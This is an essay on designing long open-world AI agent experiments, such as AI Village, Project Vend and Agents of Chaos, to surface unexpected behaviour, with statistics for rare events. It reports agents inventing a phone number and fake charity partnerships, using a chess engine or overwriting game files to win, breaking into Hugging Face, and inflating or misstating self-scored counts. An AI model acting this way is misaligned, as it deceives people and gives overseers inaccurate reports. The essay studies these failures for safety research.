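# Designing open-world agent experiments to maximize the chance of surprising behavior

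## Open-world agent experiments and what counts as a surprise

An open-world agent experiment is a long run of one or a few AI agents on a loosely specified task, usually among live users or services. Researchers learn from it mainly by reading what the agents did. In 2025 and 2026, several groups let language models run shops, raise money for charity and handle email for periods ranging from weeks to many months, partly to see failures that nobody had thought to test for.

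A language model by itself only generates text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools, so that some of its output triggers actions, such as clicking a button, running a command or sending an email. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same sense, for a model-powered entity that can plan and act toward goals over several iterations.

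The scaffold is everything around the model: the instructions, the stored memory, any procedures and checks, and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. AI Village, a project in which agents from several developers share a group chat, has a fairly simple scaffold. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes it step by step. At the start of a session, the agent receives a prompt with its identity, its tools, the current goal, recent chat and its own memory file. It reasons and takes a single action, and then the loop calls it again. After 40 actions, the agent has to write whatever it wants to keep into the memory file, which it condenses when the file grows too long. The agent needs this file because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is limited.

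A run is one continuous history of an experiment, from a starting state to its end. The agents in AI Village have pursued many goals, but they carry their memories from one goal to the next, so all their work is close to a single run.

### Five dimensions

The name "open-world evaluation" comes from Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, who classify evaluations by five questions:

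- Openness: does the agent work among live users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox, a closed environment built for the test?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on each other, or only minutes or hours?
- Number of tasks: is there one task, or a handful, that somebody can inspect closely, or a large suite?
- Human intervention: may people step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA?
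- Method of evaluation: do the evaluators mainly read the logs, or do they compute one figure across many runs?

A controlled evaluation sits at the far end on all five. It has fixed tasks and a closed environment, and it is repeated many times to obtain a score that others can reproduce and compare. Open-world evaluations give up most of that reproducibility and comparability. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents.

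The classification depends on more than one criterion. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's livestream of a Claude model playing *Pokémon*, although the game is a sandbox, because it was one very long task that people judged by watching. They leave out Anthropic's search for security flaws in Firefox, even though it had real-world results, because its main purpose was to ship fixes.

### The main experiments

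AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, launched AI Village in April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google workspace, and every few weeks the organizers set a new open-ended goal, such as raising money for a charity or finding readers on Substack. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals and 19 models by that December. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. By 2026, according to Kozobarich, 27 agents worked eight hours a day, which raised the daily total from 8 agent-hours to 216.

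Anthropic's *Project Vend* started with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout in the company's San Francisco office. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius had to make a profit by choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler. The email tool could not send real email, so the setting was less open than it appeared to the agent. The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), added newer models, better business tools and two more agents, one to manage Claudius and one to make merchandise.

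Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. In San Francisco, it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Axios confirmed on a visit that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them, Fortune (2026) reported. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona runs the company's café. Its short instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and try to work out the operational details alone (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). In November 2026, the café was still open but had yet to turn a profit (Tuutti, *Mona,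 the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026).

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues put six agents on isolated virtual machines and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. These researchers were visitors, meaning people who knowingly interact with AI agents and are outside the team running the experiment, or at least outside its controls. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had very wide affordances (the actions that an environment makes possible). They could use email and chat, use the command line without restriction, and edit their own instructions. They were not especially independent, because people initiated most of what they did.

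*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) differs from the other experiments because it is a simulation. It is set in a town of more than 40 locations, where every inhabitant is an agent with over 120 tools and a vote on the town's rules. The researchers ran five copies of the town in parallel. Four used a single model each, and the fifth mixed agents driven by models from different developers. Akkil and colleagues say the town is not a sandbox because it receives live New York weather, news and some internet access. I would place it somewhere in the middle on openness. The live data does bring in events that no experimenter wrote, but no customers enter the town, and an agent that punches another or votes to delete it hurts nobody outside the software.

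| Experiment and organizer | Agents | Setting | Length | Who could interact | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village (AI Digest) | 4 at first, 27 in 2026; several developers | Own computers, internet, group chat | Since April 2025 | Viewers in the chat until mid-2025; people online | Tekofsky; Kozobarich |
| Project Vend, phase one (Anthropic, Andon Labs) | 1, on Claude | Office shop in San Francisco | About a month | Anthropic employees | Anthropic |
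| Project Vend, phase two (same) | 3, on Claude | Office shops in San Francisco, New York, London | Months, in 2025 | Employees, then *Wall Street Journal* reporters | Anthropic |
| Andon Market (Andon Labs) | Luna, on Claude | Shop in San Francisco | Since spring 2026 | The public, staff, suppliers | KTVU; Kapoor and colleagues |
| Stockholm café (Andon Labs) | Mona, on Gemini | Café | Since April 2026 | The public, staff, suppliers | Landymore; Tuutti |
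| Agents of Chaos (Northeastern University and others) | 4 on Kimi K2.5, 2 on Claude Opus 4.6 | Virtual machines, email, Discord chat | Two weeks | Twenty AI researchers | Shapira and colleagues |
| Emergence World (Emergence AI) | Five populations, one of them mixed | Simulated town with live data | 15 days | Other agents | Akkil and colleagues |

### Why design for surprise

Designers of controlled evaluations have to decide beforehand what to score. Behavior they did not anticipate is not recorded in the score, and can even improve it. Kapoor and colleagues found an example in their own work. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, and they measured whether the app was published and how often people had to intervene. The app was published after one avoidable intervention. Kapoor and colleagues learned only from the logs that the agent had made up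 a phone number when Apple's form required one, instead of asking for it. Publication does not reveal this behavior, and counting interventions rewards it, because making up a number avoids a request for help. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their framing encouraged the invention, since they had told the agent that avoidable human help would count against it.

Showing that a system is robust takes a great deal of favorable evidence, but one concrete counterexample is enough to show that it is vulnerable, a point Shapira and colleagues take from computer security. A wide-ranging search can therefore be useful even if nobody can repeat its path. Anthropic already had a simulated vending business available, Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, and says it opened a real shop partly because of the limits of such simulations.

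A donor who had proposed AI Village to its makers in 2024, and who gave it $100,000 while it still ran four agents for two hours a day, made a broader case for the project as a qualitative benchmark of what agents can do in the real world and what they tend to do. The donor compared it to a row of pictures made by successive versions of an image generator from the same prompt, which makes progress easier to grasp than a column of scores does. The donor also argued that people who can see agents at work will generally make better decisions about them. The donor granted that AI developers might use what they saw to build stronger systems faster, but said the same objection would apply to any serious organization that evaluates AI.

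One critic did not accept the reply, arguing that capability evaluations probably do harm by default unless their designers take care to prevent AI companies from using them as training targets. The critic added that AI Village was in effect building the infrastructure for open-world evaluation at scale, and that its success would lead people with no interest in safety to copy it. Pointing out that other evaluators carry the same risk does not answer this critic, who would hold them to the same condition.

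As the critic recognized, the worry about training depends on how easily a developer can repeat the exercise. A café with real customers makes a poor training target, because nobody can reset it and run it ten thousand times. Emergence World would make a better one, because Akkil and colleagues release its prompts, logs and configurations, and an operator can switch off the live data to make runs repeatable. People who might make careless copies probably needed little inspiration by early 2026. OpenClaw was free to install, and Shapira and colleagues put the number of agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, at 2.6 million within its first weeks.

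### A list written before the run

A surprise is a behavior that was not on the list of expected behaviors the experimenters wrote before the run. They need the list because almost any behavior seems predictable once it has happened, and without it nobody can tell a discovery from something everyone expected.

AI Village shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a surprise. During two of its goals, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the adoption of a game. Tekofsky writes that people could have foreseen this and the project's other incidents, but that it is hard to predict how severe a failure will be or what form it will take. Both claims are plausible, but the first suggests that the emails were not a surprise and the second suggests that they were. If an experimenter's list of predictions had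 included "agents will sometimes state falsehoods", the emails would not count as a surprise. They would count as one if the list had instead said "an agent will fill a gap in a report with an invented figure", because that prediction doesn't cover writing to strangers or doing so hundreds of times.

So the entries need enough detail to specify what the agent does, to whom, and on roughly what scale. If an entry is too vague, every later finding will fit it, and if the entries are all too narrow, each day's log will be full of surprises. A count of surprises therefore means little without its list, and two experiments are comparable only if their lists are. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what capability they are measuring and what would follow from success. This is a related practice, but it does not cover what else the agent might do along the way. If experimenters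 kept no list, readers have only their later claim that something surprised them.

Surprises need not be dramatic. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes so that, in principle, it can keep working toward a goal on its own. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely used this feature and kept asking people for instructions, even after being explicitly asked to act autonomously. Bugs may partly explain this, since the scheduled wake-ups often failed, but the agents kept doing it after the researchers fixed their setup.

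### One run is an existence proof

Tekofsky calls the events of AI Village existence proofs, which show that a behavior can happen but not how often. Each model in AI Village has one persistent instance with one accumulated memory. After Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory, it treated its next misclick as another system fault. Tekofsky leaves open whether a fresh copy would have done the same.

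A single run gives very little information about how often a behavior occurs. If the behavior appears in that run, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its frequency across runs is 2.5 to 100 percent. Even this interval overstates the evidence, because the calculation is valid only if someone named the behavior before looking, and by definition nobody had named a surprise. An environment that allows thousands of rare oddities will produce a few of them in any long run.

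One case is still enough to refute the claim that agents of a certain kind never do a certain thing, and it can give the next controlled evaluation something to measure. But it cannot show which of two models is safer. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues gave all five populations the same roles and starting conditions and varied only the models. The results ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of a whole population, but each condition had only one town. Five towns with the same model might also have diverged, and until somebody runs them, we can't know how much of the difference came from the models.

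## How exposure, variety and reading determine the number of surprises found

Suppose an agent does some odd thing with probability p in each agent-hour, meaning one hour of work by one agent. If the hours are independent, the chance that the behavior happens at least once in n agent-hours is 1−(1−p)^n. With p = 1/200, that chance is 26 percent for 60 agent-hours and 95 percent for 600. AI Village took 75 days to accumulate 600 agent-hours when it ran four agents for two hours a day. By the end of 2025, when Tekofsky counted 11 agents working four hours a day, it took about 14 days.

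A real setting can produce many kinds of surprising behavior, each with its own p, and the expected number of different kinds that occur is the sum of 1−(1−p)^n over all of them. In an invented setting with 10 kinds at p = 1/200 and 100 kinds at p = 1/20,000, on average about 3 kinds occur in 60 hours, 12 in 600 hours and 36 in 6,000 hours. The yield, or number of distinct surprises per agent-hour or per dollar, therefore falls as exposure grows. Later finds also tend to be rarer behaviors. Between hour 600 and hour 6,000, nearly all the new kinds come from the 1/20,000 group.

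### When nothing happens

If n hours pass without the behavior, its probability per hour, p, is no higher than about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it comes from solving (1−p)^n = 0.05 for p. So after 600 hours without the behavior, its rate could still be as high as 1/200 per hour. If people ran 10,000 copies of an agent with that rate for eight hours a day, they would see the behavior about 400 times a day.

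Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) face the same limit at a much larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. At OpenAI, they test a new model by having it write the next reply in real conversations that users had with an older model. They warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to show a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The formula gives about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one such failure.

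Both formulas assume that hours are independent, but an agent carries its memory, and usually its task, from one hour of a run to the next. In Kapoor and colleagues' App Store experiment, the agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit the app, then spent ten days checking whether Apple had replied. Those 240 hours gave it far fewer than 240 separate opportunities to do something odd.

The problem is worse if an early event determines whether the behavior can occur at all. Suppose that in half of all runs, something enters the agent's memory on the first day that makes the behavior occur once per 100 hours, and that in the other half it never occurs. The average rate is still once per 200 hours, but 600 hours of one run have a 50 percent chance of revealing the behavior, instead of 95 percent, and 600 hours without it are very weak evidence about the next run. Splitting the hours among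 several runs would help, though some behaviors may need a long memory to develop.

### Forecasting a behavior that already has a name

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of rare behaviors without waiting for them to occur. A prompt that usually gets a harmless answer may get a harmful one on, say, one attempt in a thousand. They measure this probability for every prompt in a small test set, fit a line relating the ten highest values (after a transformation) to the number of prompts, and extend the line to far larger numbers. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, they use the formula above with a separate p for each prompt: 1−(1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ). When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. They did not test how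 the forecasts hold up when users start sending different kinds of prompts.

Other methods make the behavior more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weighting each sample by how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely misbehaves in the ways the original does. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) steer prompts step by step toward more severe behavior while tracking the probabilities. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model's resource consumption is severe.

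All these methods need a definition of the behavior in advance, because a program has to recognize or score it in each output. Nobody can define a surprising behavior until somebody has seen it, so the methods are most useful after an open-world experiment has found something. Once Kapoor and colleagues knew that an agent could invent a phone number for a form, anyone could estimate how often a model does this, with far fewer resources than it would take to submit another 200 apps to Apple.

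### Variety and the Good–Turing estimate

Running more hours in the same setting eventually produces mostly behavior the team has already seen. A team can estimate how close it is to that point from the share of its observations whose kind has appeared exactly once, which roughly equals the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, and according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it grew out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

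This works because we can treat an observation picked at random from the tally as if it had come last. It would then have been new if its kind occurs just once in the tally. The share of observations whose kind occurs once is therefore the share that would have been new if they had come last.

Here is an invented tally for an agent that runs a shop. The team writes down every incident that seems worth noting, whether or not it was on their list of expected behaviors.

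| Kind of incident | After 20 incidents | After 60 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discount for someone who did not qualify | 6 | 20 |
| Invented figure in a report | 4 | 14 |
| Duplicate order | 3 | 10 |
| Message to the wrong customer | 2 | 6 |
| Order for goods the shop cannot store | 1 | 3 |
| Refund paid twice | 1 | 2 |
| Argument with a supplier's automatic reply | 1 | 2 |
| Edit to its own pricing rules | 1 | 1 |
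| Job offer to a customer | 1 | 1 |
| Complaint to a city office | 0 | 1 |
| **Chance that the next incident is of a new kind** | 5/20 = 25% | 3/60 = 5% |

After 20 incidents, the team can expect a new kind of incident within about four more. After 60, it should expect to wait for about twenty more, and it would probably do better to change the goal, the model or the tools. The estimate applies only to the setting that produced the tally, so a shop that has stopped producing new kinds of incident is no evidence about what the same agent would do with a different goal.

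The estimate is also rough when the tally is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95 percent confidence, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln 80/N) of the truth for N independent observations. That is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 observations, but 67 points for 60, which guarantees almost nothing. The typical error is smaller than this worst case, so a tally of 60 may be enough for deciding to move on, but it is far too small to support a claim of safety.

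The result also depends on how finely the team sorts incidents. If the team treats every incident as its own kind, the estimate stays at 100 percent, and if it puts them all under "mistakes", the estimate drops to zero after the second incident. The team should set its sorting rules early, for the same reason that it lists expected behaviors before the run.

### From fuzzing to agents

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to another program to try to crash it. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each path through the code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library after 12 hours, and 447 paths had been taken exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours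 and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the chance had fallen below 1 in a million.

The time since the last discovery can be a misleading measure of how productive a search is. At the 12-hour mark, the fuzzer had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier, and at the 24-hour mark, 31 seconds earlier. The search had become about nine times less productive, even though the shorter gap made it look as if it was speeding up. A team that found something strange yesterday can likewise overestimate how productive its agent experiments still are.

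Böhme's fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that found new paths, so its samples are not independent. Ten minutes into the run, extrapolation predicted that the tests would reach 71.7 percent of the code after another five minutes, but they reached 83.3 percent. I expect similar jumps with agents, for instance when one gets access to a new account and a whole class of actions becomes possible.

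Agents also produce far fewer observations than fuzzers do. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) studied 5,001 sessions in which coding agents helped real users. They had a language model describe the failures and grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. As they drew some 3,000 sessions at random, the chance that the next one would contain a new kind of failure fell only from about 15 percent to below 10 percent. By that measure, ordinary coding work still has many new kinds of failure to reveal. But the categories were very narrow. At most 1,033 of the sessions contained a failure, or fewer than two such sessions per kind.

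Ordinary error margins hold for a sample size chosen in advance. If a team recalculates every week and stops as soon as the estimated chance of a new kind of failure looks low, it will too often stop on a lucky streak. Li and colleagues also address this problem, using an imaginary bet that the chance is below some threshold, say 10 percent. In the simplest version, a gambler starts with $1, which is multiplied by 1.1 after each session without a new kind of failure and by 0.1 after each session with one. If the true chance is 10 percent or more, the gambler does not gain on average and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. So the team can check after every session and stop once the money passes $20. That takes 32 sessions in a row with nothing new, and each new kind of failure sets the gambler back by about 24 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting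 points.

The guarantee requires independent sessions, and sessions are not independent when the agent has a persistent memory. The guarantee also does not account for severity, so the remaining 10 percent of failures could be typing errors or deleted databases.

### Searching for novelty

A low estimate is a reason to change the setting, but it doesn't show what to change. Research on evolving robot controllers may help with that choice. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that rewarding progress toward a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Its example is a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends. If the search keeps the robots that get closest to the exit, it fills up with robots stuck in a dead end near the exit and discards those that first move away from it, as the real route requires. Novelty search ignores distance to the exit and keeps the robots whose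 behavior differs most from that of earlier ones. It did significantly better than the goal-based search in the maze and in a task where a two-legged robot had to learn to walk.

Similarly, a team looking for dangerous behavior could learn a great deal about one failure but miss others if it makes each new setting a variation on the one that produced the most alarming result so far. With novelty search, the team would instead follow up on the most unfamiliar result, even if it was harmless.

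I think this is a useful corrective, but the evidence for it comes from simulated robots. They cost almost nothing to run, and a program can measure how far each robot's behavior differs from the others'. A run with agents may cost hundreds of dollars, and a person has to judge what is new. Novelty search can also waste runs on behavior that is new but useless. An agent with scrambled instructions would do many new things, few of them worth knowing about.

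### Reading

A team has to notice surprises as well as produce them. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts, Lehman and colleagues (2020) observe that researchers often left surprises unreported because they saw them as obstacles to their real work.

Williams and colleagues say that coverage requires simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehavior in them. Across several releases of GPT-5 models, they know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. They later found that their automated audit would have caught this before release, but they call that limited evidence because the behavior was fairly common.

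In the model, if readers notice a behavior with probability c when it occurs, the chance of finding it becomes 1−(1−cp)^n. Halving c reduces that chance as much as halving p.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team has $10,000 and that each agent-hour costs $10 to run and $30 to read. If the team reads everything, it can run 250 hours. If it reads a random half, it can run 400 hours but read only 200. Running hours that nobody will read is therefore worthwhile only if the team has some way of choosing what to read.

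A filter can help the team find more surprises on the same budget. Suppose a language model can scan each hour of log for $1, and the 5 percent of hours it flags for a person to read contain 70 percent of the surprises. Each hour now costs $10 to run, $1 to scan and, on average, $1.50 to read. The budget covers 800 hours, and the team finds as many surprises as it would in 560 fully read hours. Without the filter, the budget covers only 250 hours, which is 31 percent of 800, so the filter would be worth having even if it caught only a third of the surprises.

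That calculation assumes that the filter has the same 70 percent chance of catching each kind of surprise. A filter might instead catch seven kinds out of ten every time and never catch the other three, which is plausible if somebody built it from examples of known failures. In that case, the filter's advantage shrinks or disappears. For behaviors with p = 1/200, reading 250 hours in full finds 71 percent of the kinds, and filtering 800 hours finds 69 percent. For behaviors with p = 1/20,000, the filter still finds about twice as many, but it will never find three kinds in ten, however long the run lasts. The accuracy of real filters therefore matters, and so does whether the team also reads some unflagged hours at random.

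Certifying that little remains to be found is much more expensive than finding a few surprises. Li and colleagues needed 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new failure was below 10 percent when they had a correct label for every session. Another version of their method, which used an imperfect automatic labeler and such random checks, needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. At $10 to run a session and $30 to check one, the first version costs about $122,000 and the second about $116,000, but an automatic labeler at $1 per session would eliminate the saving.

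### What runs have cost

Kapoor and colleagues collected the costs of recent open-world evaluations, which range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and have no clear relationship to task difficulty.

| Run | Length | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the training of a small language model | Days | Under $100 |
| Design tool written by OpenAI's Codex | About 25 hours | About $200 |
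| App Store submission | 10 days | About $1,000 |
| Reimplementation of the web framework Next.js | About a week | About $1,100 |
| Web browser written by agents at Cursor | 1 week | $10,000–50,000 |
| C compiler written by Claude agents | 2 weeks | About $20,000 |
| AI Village | Since April 2025 | About $50,000 a year |

Of the $1,000 spent on the App Store run, only $25 paid for developing and submitting the app, the stage that produced the invented phone number. Almost all the rest went on checking the status of Apple's review, partly because the researchers had the agent wake every 5 minutes instead of every 30. The agent also behaved unexpectedly during the wait. Without prompting, it handed the status checks to subagents and began keeping shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Preparing the experiment took another eight hours of human work and $50.

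The donor who gave AI Village $100,000 expected the money to let it run for about eight hours a day instead of two, and estimated that running four agents around the clock would cost $400,000 a year. That is about $11 per agent-hour, close to the price in the example above. The donor also thought people working on AI safety should spend roughly $4 million a year on the project. One critic replied that this would be about 4 percent of all alignment spending, which seemed far too much for one exploration among many. These sums are mainly for computing. In mid-2025 the project also had three staff members, whose salaries probably cost more than the agents did.

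## Vague and open-ended goals

Changing an agent's goal takes almost no resources compared with running the agent for more hours, and a less specific goal leaves more of the behavior up to the agent. In AI Village, a goal is often a single sentence. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the staff post the goal in the group chat, usually on a Monday, and repeat it in each agent's standing instructions. They then send perhaps one to four more messages during the week.

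For one week in June 2026, the agents' goal was "Reduce global suffering as much as you can!" It does not specify whose suffering to reduce, by what means, within what limits, or how to measure the result, and it has no real stopping point. An agent has to fill some of these gaps before it can act. In AI Digest's account, *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), GPT-5.5 proposed a set of first-aid guides, Claude Opus 4.8 built a website for them, and the site was online eleven minutes after the week began. The agents spent the remaining days adding topics, offline access and a print version, so that first choice determined most of their later work.

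When the instruction doesn't specify what to do next, the model still has to act, and it tends to do the kind of thing its training made likely. Its memory and the other agents then reinforce the choice. The choice is informative because nobody asked for it. If the staff had told the agents to build a first-aid website, the website would have shown only that they could build one.

Four kinds of goal leave different gaps:

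| Kind of goal | Example | What the agent has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vague aim | "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" | The project, the measure of success, means, limits, stopping point |
| Clear aim, open means | Win at chess | Means and limits |
| One quantity to maximize | Raise a bank balance | Means, limits, stopping point, and sometimes what counts as a unit |
| No goal | "Choose your own goal" | Everything |

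Claude models wrote AI Digest's summaries of each goal, and AI Digest warns that the summaries may contain inaccuracies. Details found only in them are therefore less certain than those reported by AI Digest's staff.

### No goal at all

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that agents fill gaps in their instructions with trained habits. Szeider ran six models three times each with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run had ten cycles, and the model's closing note in one cycle became its input for the next. The agents could only store memories and write to a human operator.

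Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves projects in all six runs. One o3 agent began with ant colonies, invented a routing algorithm with "negative pheromones", and wrote a simulation it couldn't run. All three Claude Opus 4.1 agents philosophized about their own existence. Other agents experimented on themselves. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, for example, predicted its next action and got it wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each split between philosophy and self-experiment, and Grok 4 produced each pattern once.

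Randomly shuffling the 18 labels among the six models would give three or more models a single pattern across all their runs only about 1.2 percent of the time. This supports a real difference between models, but Szeider devised the patterns after seeing the runs. He also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, at or near zero for the models where he reports it. This makes repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4 ran at zero and still varied the most. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which favors inquiry over idleness.

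No agent in the study asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running past its session, but this is weak reassurance. By the rule of three, a behavior that never appears in 18 runs could still occur in up to about one run in six, and these agents had almost no ways to misbehave.

AI Village's free weeks give agents far more to work with. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) records that in October 2025 they made generative art, news digests and bots that used NASA data. In a free week that December, two Gemini agents compiled catalogs of supposed computer faults, with entries such as "The Toast Blockade", until a staff member told them that most of the faults were their own misclicks (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). In February 2026, the agents mostly documented themselves. They built an archive and a project timeline that grew from 276 to 487 events in two days, and Claude Sonnet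 4.6 wrote 52 essays on how agents work together. The last essay was meant to synthesize a series, most of which the agent admitted it had not read.

The agents may have produced an archive and many essays about themselves because of the message that opened the February week, not because agents left alone like to write about themselves. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reproduces the message, which also announced the retirement of the longest-serving agent, listed its hours of service, and urged everyone not to "sleep, wait, or monitor". Researchers who want to see agents' habits without a goal therefore need to keep other information out of the announcement of the free week.

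### Vague aims

Given a vague aim, the agents of AI Village tend to turn a real-world problem into something they can build on a computer. In October 2025, when the staff asked them to reduce global poverty, they spent three days on a website that checks which benefits a person can claim. They then emailed more than 50 charities, got no replies, and spent the last day on an indentation error in a configuration file, according to AI Digest's summary. For the suffering goal eight months later, they built a better website with the same weakness. When a staff member asked them to reassess every hour whether their approach was working, they answered that its measured reach was about zero.

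Kimi K2.6 tried to close that gap by proposing Spanish, French and Hindi versions of the guides to reach 2.4 billion people. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the translations were only the English text with a language code in front, and the agents did not publish them.

Neither goal is achievable, and impossible tasks can push agents toward drastic behavior. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* compares the project with an evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI agents, mostly working on impossible tasks, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. AI Village's staff write that none of their agents "stepped out of bounds" while working on poverty or suffering, and suspect this is because nobody rewards or selects these agents for success.

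That is possible, but the goal's vagueness could also explain it. An agent can always make some progress on poverty, for example by publishing another page, while an agent facing an unsolvable test either passes or fails. The claim of good conduct also holds only if "out of bounds" is read narrowly, because the poverty goal was one of two goals for which Claude agents wrote to strangers about partnerships that did not exist.

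### Clear aims with open means

In December 2025, AI Village's agents had to compete in an online chess tournament. Tekofsky reports that the only wins by checkmate came from agents that used Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any human, instead of choosing their own moves. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* adds that only the Claude agents refused to use it.

It is unclear whether this was cheating. The website, Lichess, bans computer-assisted players, and the agents raised this at the start. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* recounts that a staff member told them they could go ahead as long as they played only each other. An agent could take that to mean that the rule against engines no longer applied. The same summary, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, calls DeepSeek-V3.2's automatic player "a real achievement" but does not mention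 Stockfish, so a reader who relied on it would have missed the surprise.

A controlled test by Palisade Research leaves less doubt. Palisade told models to try to win against Stockfish and gave them command-line access. Fortune (2025) reported that many of them either asked Stockfish for their moves or overwrote the files that ran the game. No chess player would accept overwriting the files as a reading of "win". Palisade's models also had practically no honest way to win, whereas AI Village's agents were playing each other. The Village case therefore adds evidence that agents turned to the engine even against weak opponents.

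As a side task in the free week of December 2025, the staff suggested that agents "reach inbox zero", and added that some of them had emails from people who wanted to get in touch. Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 built elaborate systems for keeping track of their contacts. Plenty of people empty an inbox by archiving, so Gemini's solution would have been merely lazy if the staff had only asked for an empty inbox. But the staff had also indicated the purpose of the task by mentioning the people waiting, and Gemini still met only the literal target.

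### One quantity to maximize

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, instructs its agent to do whatever it takes to raise its bank balance. The agent could read "whatever it takes" as waiving limits on its conduct, which goes further than not mentioning them. If the agent then lies to a supplier, it is hard to tell whether it tends to lie or was following the instruction. Telling it only to make a profit would give better evidence about that tendency, though it would probably produce fewer lies.

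During the week of the suffering goal, AI Village's less capable agents had the separate task of beating as many games as they could, with some credit for impressiveness. They soon automated arithmetic exercises and counted each one as a game, and by the third day Claude Sonnet 4.6 had counted more than two million games. A staff member objected that arithmetic was neither impressive nor a video game. Within two days, the agents had finished sixteen different real games, including several text adventures from the 1980s.

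The following week's goal closed that gap by requiring agents to beat the hardest game they could, without using code or solvers. Claude Opus 4.6 beat twelve games. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead wrote a library of gameplay "protocols", and an automatic system reminded it six times that it was not playing (AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026)).

From July to November 2026, the staff tried the idea at full scale by giving each of 22 agents a different thing to maximize. According to AI Digest's summary, by the end Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made 122,729 pages about animal welfare, GLM-5.2 had recorded 81,364 "patterns" of AI wellbeing, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had logged more than 54,000 "jobs". Claude Opus 5 had disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures and publicly retracted 15 other claims.

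The agents with the largest totals could decide what counted as a page, a pattern or a job. Opus 5 could not decide what counted as a counterexample, because another agent could check whether each one worked. The comparison is loose, since the models and subjects also differed, but it suggests that researchers should let an agent define the unit if they want to see how it inflates a number. To see how hard it will work to reach a number, they should fix the unit and have someone else verify the count. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose task was to build relationships with other agents, scored itself at 98.2 until Claude Opus 4.8 found that seven of the comments it had counted did not exist. A broken tool had hidden the fact that they failed to post, and DeepSeek then lowered its score to about 30.

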